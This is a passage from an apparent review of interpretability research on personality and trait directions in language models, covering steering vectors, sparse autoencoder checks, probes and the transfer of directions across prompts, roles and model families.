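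A successful intervention also does not show what the direction represents. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* found, in three instruct models, a small set of directions that could turn wrong judgements about sums into correct ones. On new examples, a probe on these directions could not tell true sums from false ones, but another probe predicted perfectly which answer the model would give. The directions encoded the model's answer, so changing them changed the answer. A direction that seems to represent conscientiousness could similarly encode "write a long, thorough reply".

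A vector can also steer a model without being decodable. *Steerable but Not Decodable* studied vectors that make a model perform a task, such as giving a word's opposite. Some steered the model with over 90% accuracy, yet converting them into word probabilities gave incoherent results. For several, every decoder the researchers tried failed. *Causality ≠ Invariance* found that vectors for the same task can be nearly perpendicular when one comes from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts, so a vector that steers the model need not be its only representation of a concept.

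### Do steering vectors contain the concepts they are named after?

Researchers can check what a vector represents by breaking it down into sparse autoencoder features. If a vector for honesty encodes honesty, the feature for honesty should be among its largest components. *Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla, International Conference on Machine Learning workshop, 2026) applied this test to 950 concepts in Gemma 2 2B, using four steering methods at five layers. For every combination of method and layer, the matching feature was among the top 20 for at most 0.4% of concepts, or about four of the 950. None of these rates was significantly above chance.

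Vectors computed directly from activations seemed to match some features, but mostly ones for formatting and syntax. The vectors with the largest effects on behaviour came from an optimiser that adjusted them until the model produced the desired text, and they were nearly perpendicular to the features for their concepts. Shukla concludes that an effect on behaviour is not enough to show that a vector represents the concept.

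The features may be a poor yardstick, though. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) had already explained why in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, working with the same model. An autoencoder computes the strength of each feature roughly as

*f* = max(0, *w* · *a* + *b*)

where *a* is the activation, *w* is the feature's weights and *b* is a fixed offset. Ordinary activations contain a large constant part that is there whatever the text, and the offsets learn to cancel it. A steering vector is a difference between two averages, so the constant part has already gone. The offset then has nothing to cancel, and the feature lights up for no good reason.

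Mayne and colleagues showed this by feeding the autoencoder a vector of zeros, for which the strongest feature had a value of 89.06. A steering vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, gave the same feature a value of 95.04, and four of its top five features were the same as those for the zero vector. Making the steering vector longer doesn't solve the problem because it doesn't restore the constant part.

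The formula also rules out negative strengths, while a steering vector often works partly by reducing the strength of some features. Of the features active on the corrigibility prompts, 51.2% were more active on the negative prompts than on the positive ones. The autoencoder sets their strengths to zero. It can also assign a positive strength to an unrelated feature that points in roughly the opposite direction to a reduced one, as it did for two features with a cosine similarity of −0.82.

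If Shukla passed the vectors through the autoencoder in this way, we would expect low recovery even from good vectors. The near-perpendicular result is harder to dismiss, because a cosine similarity doesn't involve the offset. But it depends on the feature labelled with a concept being a good representation of that concept. Wu and colleagues found that such features detected the AxBench concepts clearly worse than mean differences did, and many of the 950 concepts come from AxBench. Mayne and colleagues propose breaking down the activations on the high and low texts separately and then subtracting the feature strengths, which is fairer because it keeps the autoencoder's inputs normal and allows negative values. Until someone repeats the test that way, Shukla's results are a good reason not to infer a vector's content from its effect, but weak evidence that the vectors lack the content.

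### Steering a construct that may not be sound

Even if a vector represents exactly what its examples have in common, it is only as good as the construct behind them. For example, few personality researchers would defend the modes of thinking that Zai and colleagues took from Jung's theory. These are eight "functions", such as introverted thinking and extraverted feeling. The scheme comes from later interpreters of Jung, and Jung himself devised no test for it. Critics of the related Myers–Briggs questionnaire object that it sorts people into types, gives inconsistent results on retesting and has weak empirical support.

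Zai and colleagues had models play fictional characters and complete a questionnaire on the eight functions. For each function, they took the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring characters and computed a mean difference from their answers to open questions. They then used these differences to steer Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B, with no role assigned, and gave them the questionnaire again. Scores on every function changed in every model. On Llama, the score for extraverted feeling started at 81.6 out of 100, fell to 39.7 at one extreme of steering and rose to 92.4 at the other.

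Scores moved mostly downwards, and none rose by more than 10.8 points. Zai and colleagues point out that the models started with high scores, which left little room to rise. The scores may have fallen because steering made the models' answers more erratic, which would pull high scores towards the score of about 50 that random answers produce. Consistent with this, the lowest score was still above 50 in 19 of the 24 combinations of model and function. The researchers discarded settings at which the model completed fewer than 80% of its questionnaires, but a questionnaire filled in at random still counts as complete. Steering with random vectors of the same length would show how much of the fall is due to disruption.

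The five scores that fell below 50 are harder to explain this way, and some of the directions probably do work. This is unsurprising because the questionnaire describes recognisable behaviour. One item for extraverted feeling reads "You feel responsible for ensuring everyone in a group feels included." A model that has learned what this sentence means can be steered towards or away from the behaviour it describes, whether or not the behaviours grouped under extraverted feeling belong together in people. The same procedure would very likely find a direction for the personality that astrology assigns to Capricorns, given enough horoscopes as data. Zai and colleagues say explicitly that their results are not evidence for Jung's theory, and a vector that changes a model's answers can't show that a construct is valid. That requires research on whether the construct's indicators occur together,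 stay stable and predict other things.

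## Testing across prompts, situations and tasks

A trait is supposed to carry over from one situation to another, and psychologists have long argued about how far human behaviour does so. According to W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*, Walter Mischel triggered much of the argument in 1968 by claiming that people behave too inconsistently for broad traits to describe them. *How Similar Are Students' Aggregated State Emotions to Their Self-Reported Trait Emotions?* recounts Seymour Epstein's reply that stable dispositions can exist even if situations have strong effects. *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* concludes that both sides were right, because traits predict single acts poorly but typical behaviour over long periods very well. Averaging explains much of this difference. If conscientiousness measured on one occasion correlates only 0.2 with conscientiousness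 measured on another, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a correlation of 0.83 between averages over 20 occasions. The occasions have to differ, though, because averaging 20 answers to the same prompt shows only how a model handles that prompt.

### A ladder of tests

Suppose a researcher has built a direction for conscientiousness from sentences like the one about Dana setting aside Thursday to check the figures. She can test it on conditions increasingly different from her examples, listed below in rough order of difficulty.

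| Rung | Example |
|---|---|
| Reworded prompts | Dana keeps Thursday free to go over the numbers |
| New situations | A nurse rereads a dosage before giving the medicine |
| New response formats | The model writes a paragraph of advice instead of choosing A or B |
| New tasks | The model repairs a program instead of giving advice |
| New roles | The model does all this while playing a careless salesperson |

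When the prompt, situation or task changes, a researcher can test whether the score still tracks conscientious behaviour and whether steering still changes that behaviour. If the model works carelessly when it plays a careless salesperson, a good measure should give it a lower score. Consistent behaviour across these changes would be evidence for a different claim, that the model itself has the trait.

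### Reworded prompts

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, tested whether sparse autoencoder features for personality traits still activate when sentences are reworded. They used one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. For each Big Five trait, another language model wrote 500 pairs of sentences. Both sentences in a pair began with the same situation, such as a boss who needs a project finished by the end of the day. One ended with a reaction high in the trait, such as organising the work, and the other with a reaction low in it, such as procrastinating. The researchers looked for features that were active in many more sentences of one kind than the other, then rewrote the sentences with different vocabulary and grammar. The table shows how many of the 500 high and 500 low sentences activated the chosen feature.

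| Trait | Original: high / low | Gap | Reworded: high / low | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 347 / 31 | 316 | 349 / 20 | 329 |
| Extraversion | 429 / 110 | 319 | 446 / 148 | 298 |
| Agreeableness | 202 / 45 | 157 | 224 / 64 | 160 |
| Neuroticism | 322 / 48 | 274 | 252 / 101 | 151 |
| Openness | 234 / 102 | 132 | 208 / 113 | 95 |

All five gaps stayed above 80, the minimum Zhang and colleagues had required when choosing features. But the neuroticism gap shrank by 45%, so that feature probably responded partly to particular words. Rewording also doesn't change the content, so a feature for general disapproval could pass this test, since a procrastinator is still less admirable than someone who organises the work.

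The conscientiousness feature was active mainly on full stops, so looking at its most active tokens reveals little about what it represents. Zhang and colleagues think it reflects the meaning of the clause before the stop. This is plausible, since Bogdan and Lindsey could also read characters' traits from activations at full stops.

A researcher can also change the prompts used to extract the direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested this on Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 sets of two-option questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Seven types of prompt differed in whether they included an instruction to show the behaviour, five worked examples, or the answer itself. Vectors for the same behaviour from different prompt types had cosine similarities of 0.07 to 0.86. Some of the low values arise because Braun recorded activations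 at the answer for some types and just before it for others. Vectors from all seven types still shifted the model's answers as intended on average, and no type was clearly better than the rest. Changing the prompt can therefore alter the direction a great deal without removing the average steering effect.

### New situations

Before testing their features in new situations, Zhang and colleagues tried each candidate on six questions, one for each narrower component of the trait. They accepted a candidate if steering with it produced a clear change in line with the trait on at least one question. This rule is lenient, because a useless feature with a one in ten chance of passing each question would pass at least one of the six 47% of the time. Expert review made the selection stricter. In a check on 723 candidates, the language model that did the first round of judging accepted 286, while three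 psychologists accepted 138, of which 103 were also on the model's list. The rule also fits poorly with the idea of a broad trait, because a feature that affects only orderliness can be accepted as a feature for conscientiousness.

The researchers then steered the model on TRAIT, a benchmark in which users describe realistic situations and ask for advice. The model wrote out its reasoning and chose an option that reflected either a high or low level of the trait. The table gives the percentage of high-trait choices.

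| Trait | Steered down | No steering | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 39.7 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| Neuroticism | 10.2 | 21.2 | 44.1 |
| Agreeableness | 62.8 | 70.5 | 78.5 |
| Conscientiousness | 82.9 | 87.0 | 90.4 |
| Openness | 51.6 | 52.1 | 54.4 |

With autoencoder features, every trait moved in the expected order and at least 94% of the answers remained usable. But openness moved by less than three points in total, which is hard to count as control. Mean-difference vectors had larger effects on agreeableness and openness, but they lowered extraversion and conscientiousness in both steering directions. For neuroticism, only 14% of answers remained usable when steering up and 28% when steering down. Zhang and colleagues used one fixed strength for all of these vectors. Blas and colleagues gained a lot by tuning the strength for each trait, so the comparison doesn't show that autoencoder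 features steer better.

These percentages are averages over many situations, so they can hide a lot of failures. Braun measured the effect of steering on each of 500 test questions per behaviour and found that it made the intended answer less likely on about a third of them. This proportion ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours, and 50% is what one would expect from a vector with no consistent effect.

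Two properties of the training examples predicted how well a behaviour could be steered: how clearly the activations for the two poles separated along the steering direction, and how closely the differences from individual contrast pairs agreed in direction. Suppose two pairs give the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their average, (2, 0), is almost as long as either of them. The differences (0.5, 2) and (0.5, −2) are about as long as the first two, but their second components cancel, so their average, (0.5, 0), is only a quarter as long as either. In Braun's data, a typical difference was about twice as long as the average for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable. Researchers can calculate these ratios before steering, and if all the differences have the same length, they correspond to average cosines with the steering vector of about 0.5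 and less than 0.25.

Researchers should compare only directions that come from the same type of prompt. In Braun's study, adding an instruction or worked examples to the training prompts made the activation differences agree much more closely with one another, but steering became no more reliable. The shared text probably added the same component to every difference.

Vectors from different prompt types tended to work poorly on the same behaviours. Braun concludes that a single direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents those behaviours. The question sets could also be the cause. If the questions in a set don't all measure the same thing, no single direction will fit them all, however the model represents each one.

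### New response formats

To test steering with their regression directions, Frising and Balcells showed Llama 3.3 70B five extraverted and five introverted statements and asked it to pick the five that suited it best. As they increased the steering strength, the model's choices moved steadily from introverted to extraverted statements. They tested only extraversion this way, and half the statements came from the questionnaire used to derive the directions.

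The vector made by averaging activations over the whole prompt steered most reliably. The vector from the prompt's last token did not steer reliably, although the last-token directions had separated trait adjectives cleanly. Zhang and colleagues found a similar case, a feature that was active in 88% of conscientious sentences and 10% of the opposite kind but hardly changed what the model wrote.

Frising and Balcells saw little effect from steering on open-ended requests, such as describing a difficult decision or replying to an unhappy customer. They read the answers rather than scoring them, so they could have missed modest changes. They also added the vector only at the last token of the prompt, and its influence may fade over a long answer. Blas and colleagues, who steered at every token, found clear effects on short replies. The weak result is probably due more to the steering method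 than to free text, but nobody has compared the two methods on the same long-answer tasks.

### New tasks

A steering vector that works on short questions may be too weak or too strong on other tasks. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, made vectors for 36 features of writing style, such as a formal tone or rhetorical questions, in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tuned each vector's layer and strength on short questions about everyday subjects like exercise and coffee, then kept those settings while the models summarised documents and wrote emails.

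Many vectors changed strength. In both models, the vectors for second-person narration and for sections with headings became much weaker, while the vector for tweet-style writing became stronger. More style vectors weakened in summaries than in emails, perhaps because summaries are usually impersonal.

Part of this may come from differences in measurement. GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers to the short questions on a scale from 0 to 100, while GPT-4o judged the summaries and emails on a scale from −2 to 2. Subbiah and colleagues also chose each setting because it did best on five questions, so some decline was likely even on new questions of the same kind. That choice can't explain why some vectors became stronger. The traits tested were stylistic, and psychological ones might carry over better or worse. Still, a researcher who tunes a steering vector on one task should retune it for the next.

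The vectors worked less well in combination. When Subbiah and colleagues added two at once on the original short questions, the average score for the intended styles fell by 16 to 40 points out of 100, depending on the model and the method of combination. When four were combined on the writing tasks, most methods produced little or none of the intended styles. A personality consists of several traits, so tests of single vectors may overstate how well a personality could be built from them.

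Subbiah and colleagues warn that researchers who use these vectors to monitor a model could face the same problem. The concern is reasonable, but their experiments tested only steering. A direction could still track a style in emails even if the steering strength needed to produce that style has changed.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a different kind of task, SocialEval, which uses social scripts to test abilities such as teamwork and anger management. Steering towards extraversion made the model better at expressing itself but worse at managing details. Steering towards conscientiousness improved teamwork and the ability to handle responsibilities. They take these mixtures of gains and losses as evidence that the features act like human traits. But personality research is so extensive that one can find support for many patterns after seeing the results. They also considered the openness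 feature's effects typical of openness, although it had barely affected openness on TRAIT. Writing down predictions before the experiment and comparing the results with those from randomly chosen features would make this a much stronger test.

### New roles

A role can change the traits a model displays, whatever personality the prompt asks for. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 hold conversations as a chat partner, a salesperson in an electronics shop or a customer, and another model rated its personality from the text. The role accounted for about 42% of the variation in openness, compared with 25% for an instruction to be open. For conscientiousness in ordinary chat, an instruction to speak rationally or emotionally accounted for 64% of the variation, and an instruction to be conscientious for only 7%.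 Neuroticism was the exception, since the instruction to be neurotic had far more effect than any other factor. The study measured only text, but its results show why a trait score taken in ordinary chat might not describe the same model acting as a salesperson.

Psychologists call a situation strong when people behave much the same in it whatever their personality, as when bold and cautious drivers both stop at a red light. A character description in the prompt seems to have a similar effect on a model. When Frising and Balcells added a description of an extraverted person to their ten-statement test, the model kept choosing extraverted statements even when they steered it towards introversion.

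*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) tested roles more thoroughly. It studied preferences between tasks, which aren't Big Five traits but raise the same question. The researchers had Gemma 3 27B repeatedly choose between two tasks from a pool of 6,000, and calculated from its choices how much it preferred each task. They trained a linear probe to predict these preferences from activations at the end of the request. With no role assigned, the probe's predictions for new tasks correlated 0.87 with the preferences. The correlation was still 0.83 for tasks on topics the probe hadn't been trained on, so the probe handled new situations well.

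The researchers then had Gemma play six roles, including a mathematician, a slacker and an evil character. A probe trained on the default assistant could seem to work for another role just because the two like similar tasks. Gilg and colleagues therefore checked whether the probe's predictions correlated better with the role's preferences than the assistant's own preferences did. For the evil character, the correlations were 0.24 for the probe and −0.15 for the assistant's preferences. They also trained a probe on each of the seven characters, including the default assistant, and tested it on the other six. In all 42 combinations, the probe's correlation was higher than the correlation between the two characters' preferences.

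This shows that the roles share some of their representation of preferences, but it doesn't make the probe a good measure in a new role. A correlation of 0.24 corresponds to about 6% of the variance. In the 30 combinations that didn't involve the default assistant, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.43 with the preferences of the role Gemma was playing, and 0.67 with those of the role the probe was trained on. Someone who applied such a probe to an unfamiliar role would mostly be measuring the preferences of the role it was trained on. Spreading 2,000 training tasks over four roles instead of one raised the average correlation for a role left out of training from 0.49 to 0.71.

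Steering carried over to other roles much better than prediction did. Gilg and colleagues added the assistant's direction to the words describing one task and subtracted it from those describing the other. Reversing the signs moved the average chance of choosing a given task across the six roles from about 5% to 95%. As in the emotion study of Claude, steering on a task's description might change how the model interprets the task. In open-ended answers, the effect of steering seemed to depend on the role. Adding the direction seemed to make the evil character more evil but did not measurably change how evil the default assistant was.

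When the role came from further training, probes trained on one character predicted almost nothing about the other's preferences. Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 122B to behave as a sadist. The default assistant's probe had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's preferences, and the sadist's probe had one of 0.05 with the assistant's, although each probe worked well on its own character (0.94 and 0.71). The sadist's preferences were roughly the reverse of the assistant's, so the baseline in a comparison like the one for Gemma would probably be below zero. A correlation near zero might then count as slight transfer, but the probe would still be useless for measuring the other character's preferences.

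Further training doesn't always have this effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, at least at the best layer for each character, a probe from the ordinary instruct model beat the comparison figure for all 11 characters that other researchers had trained into the model. The two experiments differ in model family, size and kind of training, so we can't tell from them which difference matters.

### Which rungs the methods pass

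| Rung | Does the score still track the trait? | Does steering still work? |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded prompts | Yes, but weakly for some traits | Yes, on average |
| New situations | Yes for preferences, uncertain for traits | On average for most of the Big Five, often not in single cases |
| New response formats | Hardly tested | Yes for fixed choices, mixed for free text |
| New tasks | Hardly tested | Yes, but at an unpredictable strength |
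| New roles | Partly for prompted roles, barely for a trained one in Qwen | Yes for choices between tasks, no for extraversion against a character description |

Steering has worked most clearly in experiments where the model chooses between fixed options and the researcher averages over many questions. These results support predictions about average behaviour, much as human traits do, but not about how the model will respond to the next request. Most of the evidence that scores track traits comes from sentences that a language model wrote to display those traits.

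Few studies have tested whether a trait score recorded while a model does ordinary tasks predicts its behaviour on other tasks. A researcher could record conscientiousness scores for many models on 20 varied tasks, with no persona in the prompt, then measure how carefully each model does 20 other tasks. She would first need to standardise the scores within each model, because activations from different models have no common scale. Comparing many versions of one model, each given slightly different further training, would mostly avoid this problem.

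## Testing across model families, sizes and stages of training

A trait direction is a list of numbers, one for each entry in a particular model's activations. A researcher who finds a direction for conscientiousness in Llama 3.1 8B may want to know whether Qwen or a larger Llama has a matching one, and whether the direction existed before instruction training. If models represent the trait in much the same way, one careful validation study could apply to many of them. Otherwise, she has to repeat the validation for each model.

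### Why a cosine between two models means nothing

Activations have 4,096 entries in Llama 3.1 8B and 3,584 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so the cosine similarity between a vector from one and a vector from the other is undefined. It can be computed between Llama and Mistral 7B, which also has 4,096 entries, but the result isn't informative. The two models' training started from different random weights, so the 12th entry in one, for example, has no connection with the 12th entry in the other.

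Suppose model A's directions for warmth and honesty are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and model B's are (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6). B's vectors are A's rotated by 90 degrees, so the cosine between warmth and honesty is 0.6 in both models. Comparing the vectors directly across models hides this similarity, because the two warmth vectors have a cosine of 0, and so do the two honesty vectors.

Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, used stories and pictures to compute vectors for six emotions, such as fear and disgust, in models that read both images and text. Vectors for the same emotion in Ministral-3 8B and Qwen3-VL 8B had cosines near zero. But a rotation fitted on five of the emotions raised the average cosine for the sixth to 0.31, while the same procedure with random vectors gave about zero.

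Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing similarity matrices. They compute the cosines among several directions within each model, then correlate the two models' matrices, as in the Mantel comparison between models and people. This method needs a fair number of directions, because two directions give only one cosine per model, which is too few to correlate. It also can't transfer a direction from one model to another.

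### Anchor coordinates

Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, describe each direction by its similarity to a fixed set of prompts, which they call anchors. Every model reads the same *N* anchors. If *a*ᵢ is a model's activation on anchor *i* and μ is the average over all anchors, then

*â*ᵢ = (*a*ᵢ − μ) / ‖*a*ᵢ − μ‖

and the anchor coordinates of a direction *v* of length 1 are

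*u*ᵢ = *â*ᵢ · *v*

This gives *N* numbers for any model, whatever the length of its activations, so cosines between models become possible. To transfer a direction, the researcher averages its coordinates over several source models to get *c*, and rebuilds it from the new model's own anchors:

*v̂* = *c*₁*â*₁ + *c*₂*â*₂ + … + *c*_N*â*_N

The new model never has to read any examples of the trait.

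In a small example with four anchors, model A has two entries per activation. After centring and scaling, its anchors are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). If its direction for conscientiousness is (0.6, 0.8), the coordinates are 0.6, −0.6, 0.8 and −0.8. Model B has three entries per activation, and its anchors are (0, 1, 0), (0, −1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1). Rebuilding the direction in model B from these coordinates gives (0, 1.2, 1.6), which points the same way as (0, 0.6, 0.8).

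But suppose that running examples of conscientiousness through model B would have given the vector (0.8, 0.36, 0.48). Its anchor coordinates are 0.36, −0.36, 0.48 and −0.48, which have a cosine of 1.00 with model A's. Yet the rebuilt direction has a cosine of only 0.60 with B's vector. Most of that vector lies along the first entry, where the anchors never vary, so the coordinates don't capture that part. High similarity between anchor coordinates shows agreement only in the part of the space that the anchors cover.

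The anchors in this example are also evenly spread. Real anchors tend to vary much more along some directions than others, which pulls the rebuilt vector towards those directions. This can make unrelated traits look alike in anchor coordinates, so researchers need to compare the similarity between matching traits with the similarity between different ones.

### Ten directions in five model families

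Kim and Han took 300 anchors from 15 standard benchmark sources and tested five instruct models of 7 to 14 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Mistral, Phi-4 and Gemma 2. In each model, they computed ten directions as mean differences at the last token of a prompt. Among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, matching directions had an average similarity of 0.79 in anchor coordinates. Gemma's average similarity to the other four was 0.19. Its similarity to them was fairly high for mathematics (0.62 to 0.63) but slightly negative for factual questions and scientific reasoning.

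The similarity of 0.79 is harder to judge because Kim and Han picked each model's layer to maximise it and averaged over only matching directions. However, their plots show the directions grouping by subject, so the similarity isn't just a general resemblance.

They also trained classifiers on anchor coordinates from some families and tested them on a family left out of training. The table shows six of the ten contrasts, averaged over the four similar families. Detection is the probability that a random high example scores above a random low one, so guessing would give 0.50. The last column gives the average of the published similarities between pairs of models.

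| Direction | High examples | Low examples | Detection | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Toxic online comments | News articles | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Mathematics | School maths problems | Exam questions without maths | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Sycophancy | Prompts that invite flattery | Matching neutral prompts | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Refusal | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Sentiment | Positive film reviews | Negative film reviews | 0.88 | 0.76 |
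| Emotion | Angry texts | Joyful texts | 0.77 | 0.85 |

A classifier can separate toxic comments from news articles by genre alone, so perfect detection there is only weak evidence that it detects toxicity. Detection could be much lower when both sets of examples came from the same dataset, as with anger and joy. But examples from the same dataset can also differ in ways other than the trait being tested. The sycophancy prompts, for instance, may be so easy to tell apart because only one kind contains the user's opinion.

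Dataset differences explain the similarity between directions less well. The direction from joy to anger can't reflect a difference in genre, yet it was about as similar across the four families as the other directions were. The choice of anchors may still favour some contrasts, because Kim and Han took some anchors from the same benchmarks as the examples, including the maths problems and the toxic comments. No prompt appears in both sets, but these anchors will still be sensitive to a benchmark's style.

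Few of the ten directions concern psychology, and none represents a Big Five trait. The sycophancy direction tracks the kind of prompt the model is reading rather than whether the model flatters anyone. The study is therefore better evidence for the method than for any claim about personality.

For the steering test, Kim and Han rebuilt directions in Mistral from the other four models. The table shows how much each outcome changed between the strongest negative and strongest positive steering.

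| Outcome in Mistral | Rebuilt direction | Mistral's own direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate, original dataset | +0.22 | +0.31 | +0.03 |
| Refusal rate, new dataset (XSTest) | +0.46 | +0.55 | +0.02 |
| Positive sentiment | +0.23 | +0.50 | +0.07 |
| Anger minus joy | +0.53 | +1.17 | −0.12 |

The rebuilt directions clearly steered Mistral's output, but for sentiment and emotion they had less than half the effect of Mistral's own directions. A classifier scored Mistral's unsteered texts as more joyful than angry by 0.51. At the highest steering strength, the rebuilt direction reduced that gap to 0.20, while Mistral's own direction made the texts more angry than joyful by 0.30.

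### Fitting a map between models

A more flexible approach is to run the same texts through both models and fit a linear regression that predicts one model's activations from the other's:

*h*_B ≈ *h*_A*W* + *b*

A direction then transfers as *v*_B = *v*_A*W*. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 11 instruct models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. It measured how often a transferred refusal direction made a model refuse harmless requests, as a percentage of the effect of the model's own refusal direction.

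A map fitted on 5,400 ordinary questions recovered 54% of the effect. When Armstrong and colleagues added 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests, without labels, to the fitting texts, the figure rose to 102%. A map fitted only on maths problems recovered 2%, and random directions recovered at most 1%. As in the anchor example, this is because fitting a map cannot reveal how two models correspond along directions in which the texts hardly vary. The texts used to fit a map for transferring a conscientiousness direction should therefore include some about careful and careless people.

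Model size made little difference to transfer. A refusal direction from Llama 3.2 1B, applied to Llama 3.1 70B, had 101% of the effect of the larger model's own direction, and the reverse transfer reached 96%. The other tools tested detected correct answers and positive reviews, so we don't know whether tools for personality traits would transfer as well.

The vision-language study found similar transfer for emotions. Xing and colleagues fitted a rotation on 3,000 general photographs, which raised the average cosine between Ministral's and Qwen's emotion vectors from near zero to 0.47. They then used the vectors to steer how Qwen described the emotion on a face. Ministral's vectors had essentially no selective effect before the rotation. After it, they raised the log-probability of the matching emotion by 3.33, about two thirds of the 4.96 rise produced by Qwen's own vectors. These vectors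 concern emotions the model sees in other people, as in most of the trait studies.

*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) summarises a less favourable result from a 2026 study by Agarwal. Agarwal translated concept directions between five models in all 20 ordered pairs. Steering with the translated directions succeeded 71.0% of the time, compared with a baseline of 65.7%, and the difference wasn't significant. But each model's own directions succeeded only 68.0% of the time, barely above the baseline, so the test can't show much about transfer.

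The successful maps also cast doubt on the idea that Gemma represents behaviour differently from other families. Armstrong and colleagues' refusal directions recovered at least 97% of the native effect in every target, including three sizes of Gemma 2. Xing and colleagues averaged emotion vectors over three other models and used the result to steer Gemma 3 at 12 and 27 billion parameters. Gemma's low similarity in the anchor study may therefore come from the study's method. Anchor coordinates use unadjusted cosines, so a few very large entries in Gemma's activations could dominate them, whereas a regression can give those entries less weight. Repeating the anchor study after rescaling the entries would test this.

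### Twenty-one emotions in twelve small models

*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) makes the broadest comparison of similarity matrices, covering base and instruct versions of six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Jeong gave each model short third-person passages about 20 emotions and a neutral state, averaged the last-token activations for each of the 21 states, and subtracted the overall average. The 21 vectors give 210 pairwise cosines per model. Jeong compared these between models with a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the values.

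The correlations among the instruct versions of Qwen 2.5, SmolLM2, Llama 3.2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral ranged from 0.74 to 0.92 and averaged 0.83. Jeong counts these as five families, although two are generations of Llama, and that pair had the highest correlation. Base and instruct versions of the same model correlated at 0.92 or more. Because the base models in Jeong's study only had to read, this result supports the suspicion that those in Hsu and colleagues' study scored badly because they drifted out of character.

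Some of the agreement between models comes from giving them all the same material. Xing and colleagues compared similarity tables while changing one thing at a time. Different models given the same stories or pictures had a median correlation of 0.95, while one model given different sources had a median of 0.66. With six emotions, each table has just 15 cosines, so these figures are rough. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) used two sets of stories, one written by each of the models it studied, to separate the influence of the model from that of the stories. It still found a leading dimension that followed human ratings of pleasantness, with correlations of up to 0.76 in Apertus 8B and 0.83 in Gemma 4 E4B.

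Gemma was the outlier again. The base version of Gemma 3 1B correlated at only about 0.2 with every other model, and the instruct version at 0.53 to 0.63 with the main five. Jeong notes that even unrelated sentences, such as "Today is Tuesday" and "Paris is the capital of France", had almost identical activations in the base model, with an average cosine of 0.997. Because this leaves little variation to measure, Jeong treats the low correlations as unreliable and recommends reporting the average cosine between unrelated sentences for every model. Subtracting that average from the table of cosines would not change the correlations, because subtracting a constant doesn't affect a correlation.

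The number format may also be part of the cause. Jeong stored activations as 16-bit floating-point numbers, and the base version of Gemma 3 1B produced invalid values from about layer 12 onwards. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, had the same problem with Gemma 2 27B. Switching to a 16-bit format with a wider range solved it, and the resulting vectors had cosine similarities of at least 0.9998 with those computed using 32-bit numbers.

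### How much the extraction method matters

Jeong also tested how much the emotion geometry depends on the extraction method. Two instruct models wrote stories about each emotion, instead of reading passages, while Jeong recorded their activations. The table gives the rank correlation between similarity matrices from the same model after each change.

| What changed | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
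| Reading or generating | 0.091 | 0.355 |
| Eight settings within generation | 0.019 | 0.033 |
| 16-bit or 8-bit numbers | 0.215 | 0.527 |
| Reading at 16 bits or generating at 8 bits | 0.409 | 0.325 |

The eight settings include the number of stories, the token and layer recorded, and whether the prompt used the chat format. Jeong describes one side of that comparison inconsistently, but the figures fit the version in which both sides used 16-bit numbers. Given these results, two studies described as using "generation-based extraction" could find unrelated geometries in the same model.

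The figures for Mistral suggest that noise also contributed. Changing both the method and the number format left a correlation of 0.409, while changing the method alone left 0.091. If each change moved the vectors further from the original, we would expect the correlation to be lower after both changes than after one.

The small number of distinct stories is a likely source of noise. For each emotion, Jeong generated ten stories from each of five prompts, but always took the most likely next token. This produces the same story each time a prompt is repeated, so the 50 samples probably contain only five distinct stories. Always taking the most likely token would also exaggerate the effect of the number format, because a tiny rounding difference can change one word, after which the rest of the story may differ. The two sets of vectors then come from different texts. Running the same finished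 stories through the model in both formats would isolate the effect of the number format.

The safest way to compare model families is to use the same texts, token rule and number format in every model. Splitting the texts in half and correlating the results from the two halves within each model would then show how much noise limits agreement. If the two halves correlate at only 0.4 in Mistral, a correlation of 0.4 between Mistral and Llama is as good as one could expect.

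### Same geometry, different behaviour

Two of Jeong's models, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B, behaved very differently when a user insisted on a wrong answer over five turns. Qwen gave in on eight of ten questions and Llama on two. Llama also followed formatting instructions better, such as writing exactly three sentences, scoring 0.85 compared with Qwen's 0.61. Yet their emotion matrices correlated at 0.81, about the average for the five families.

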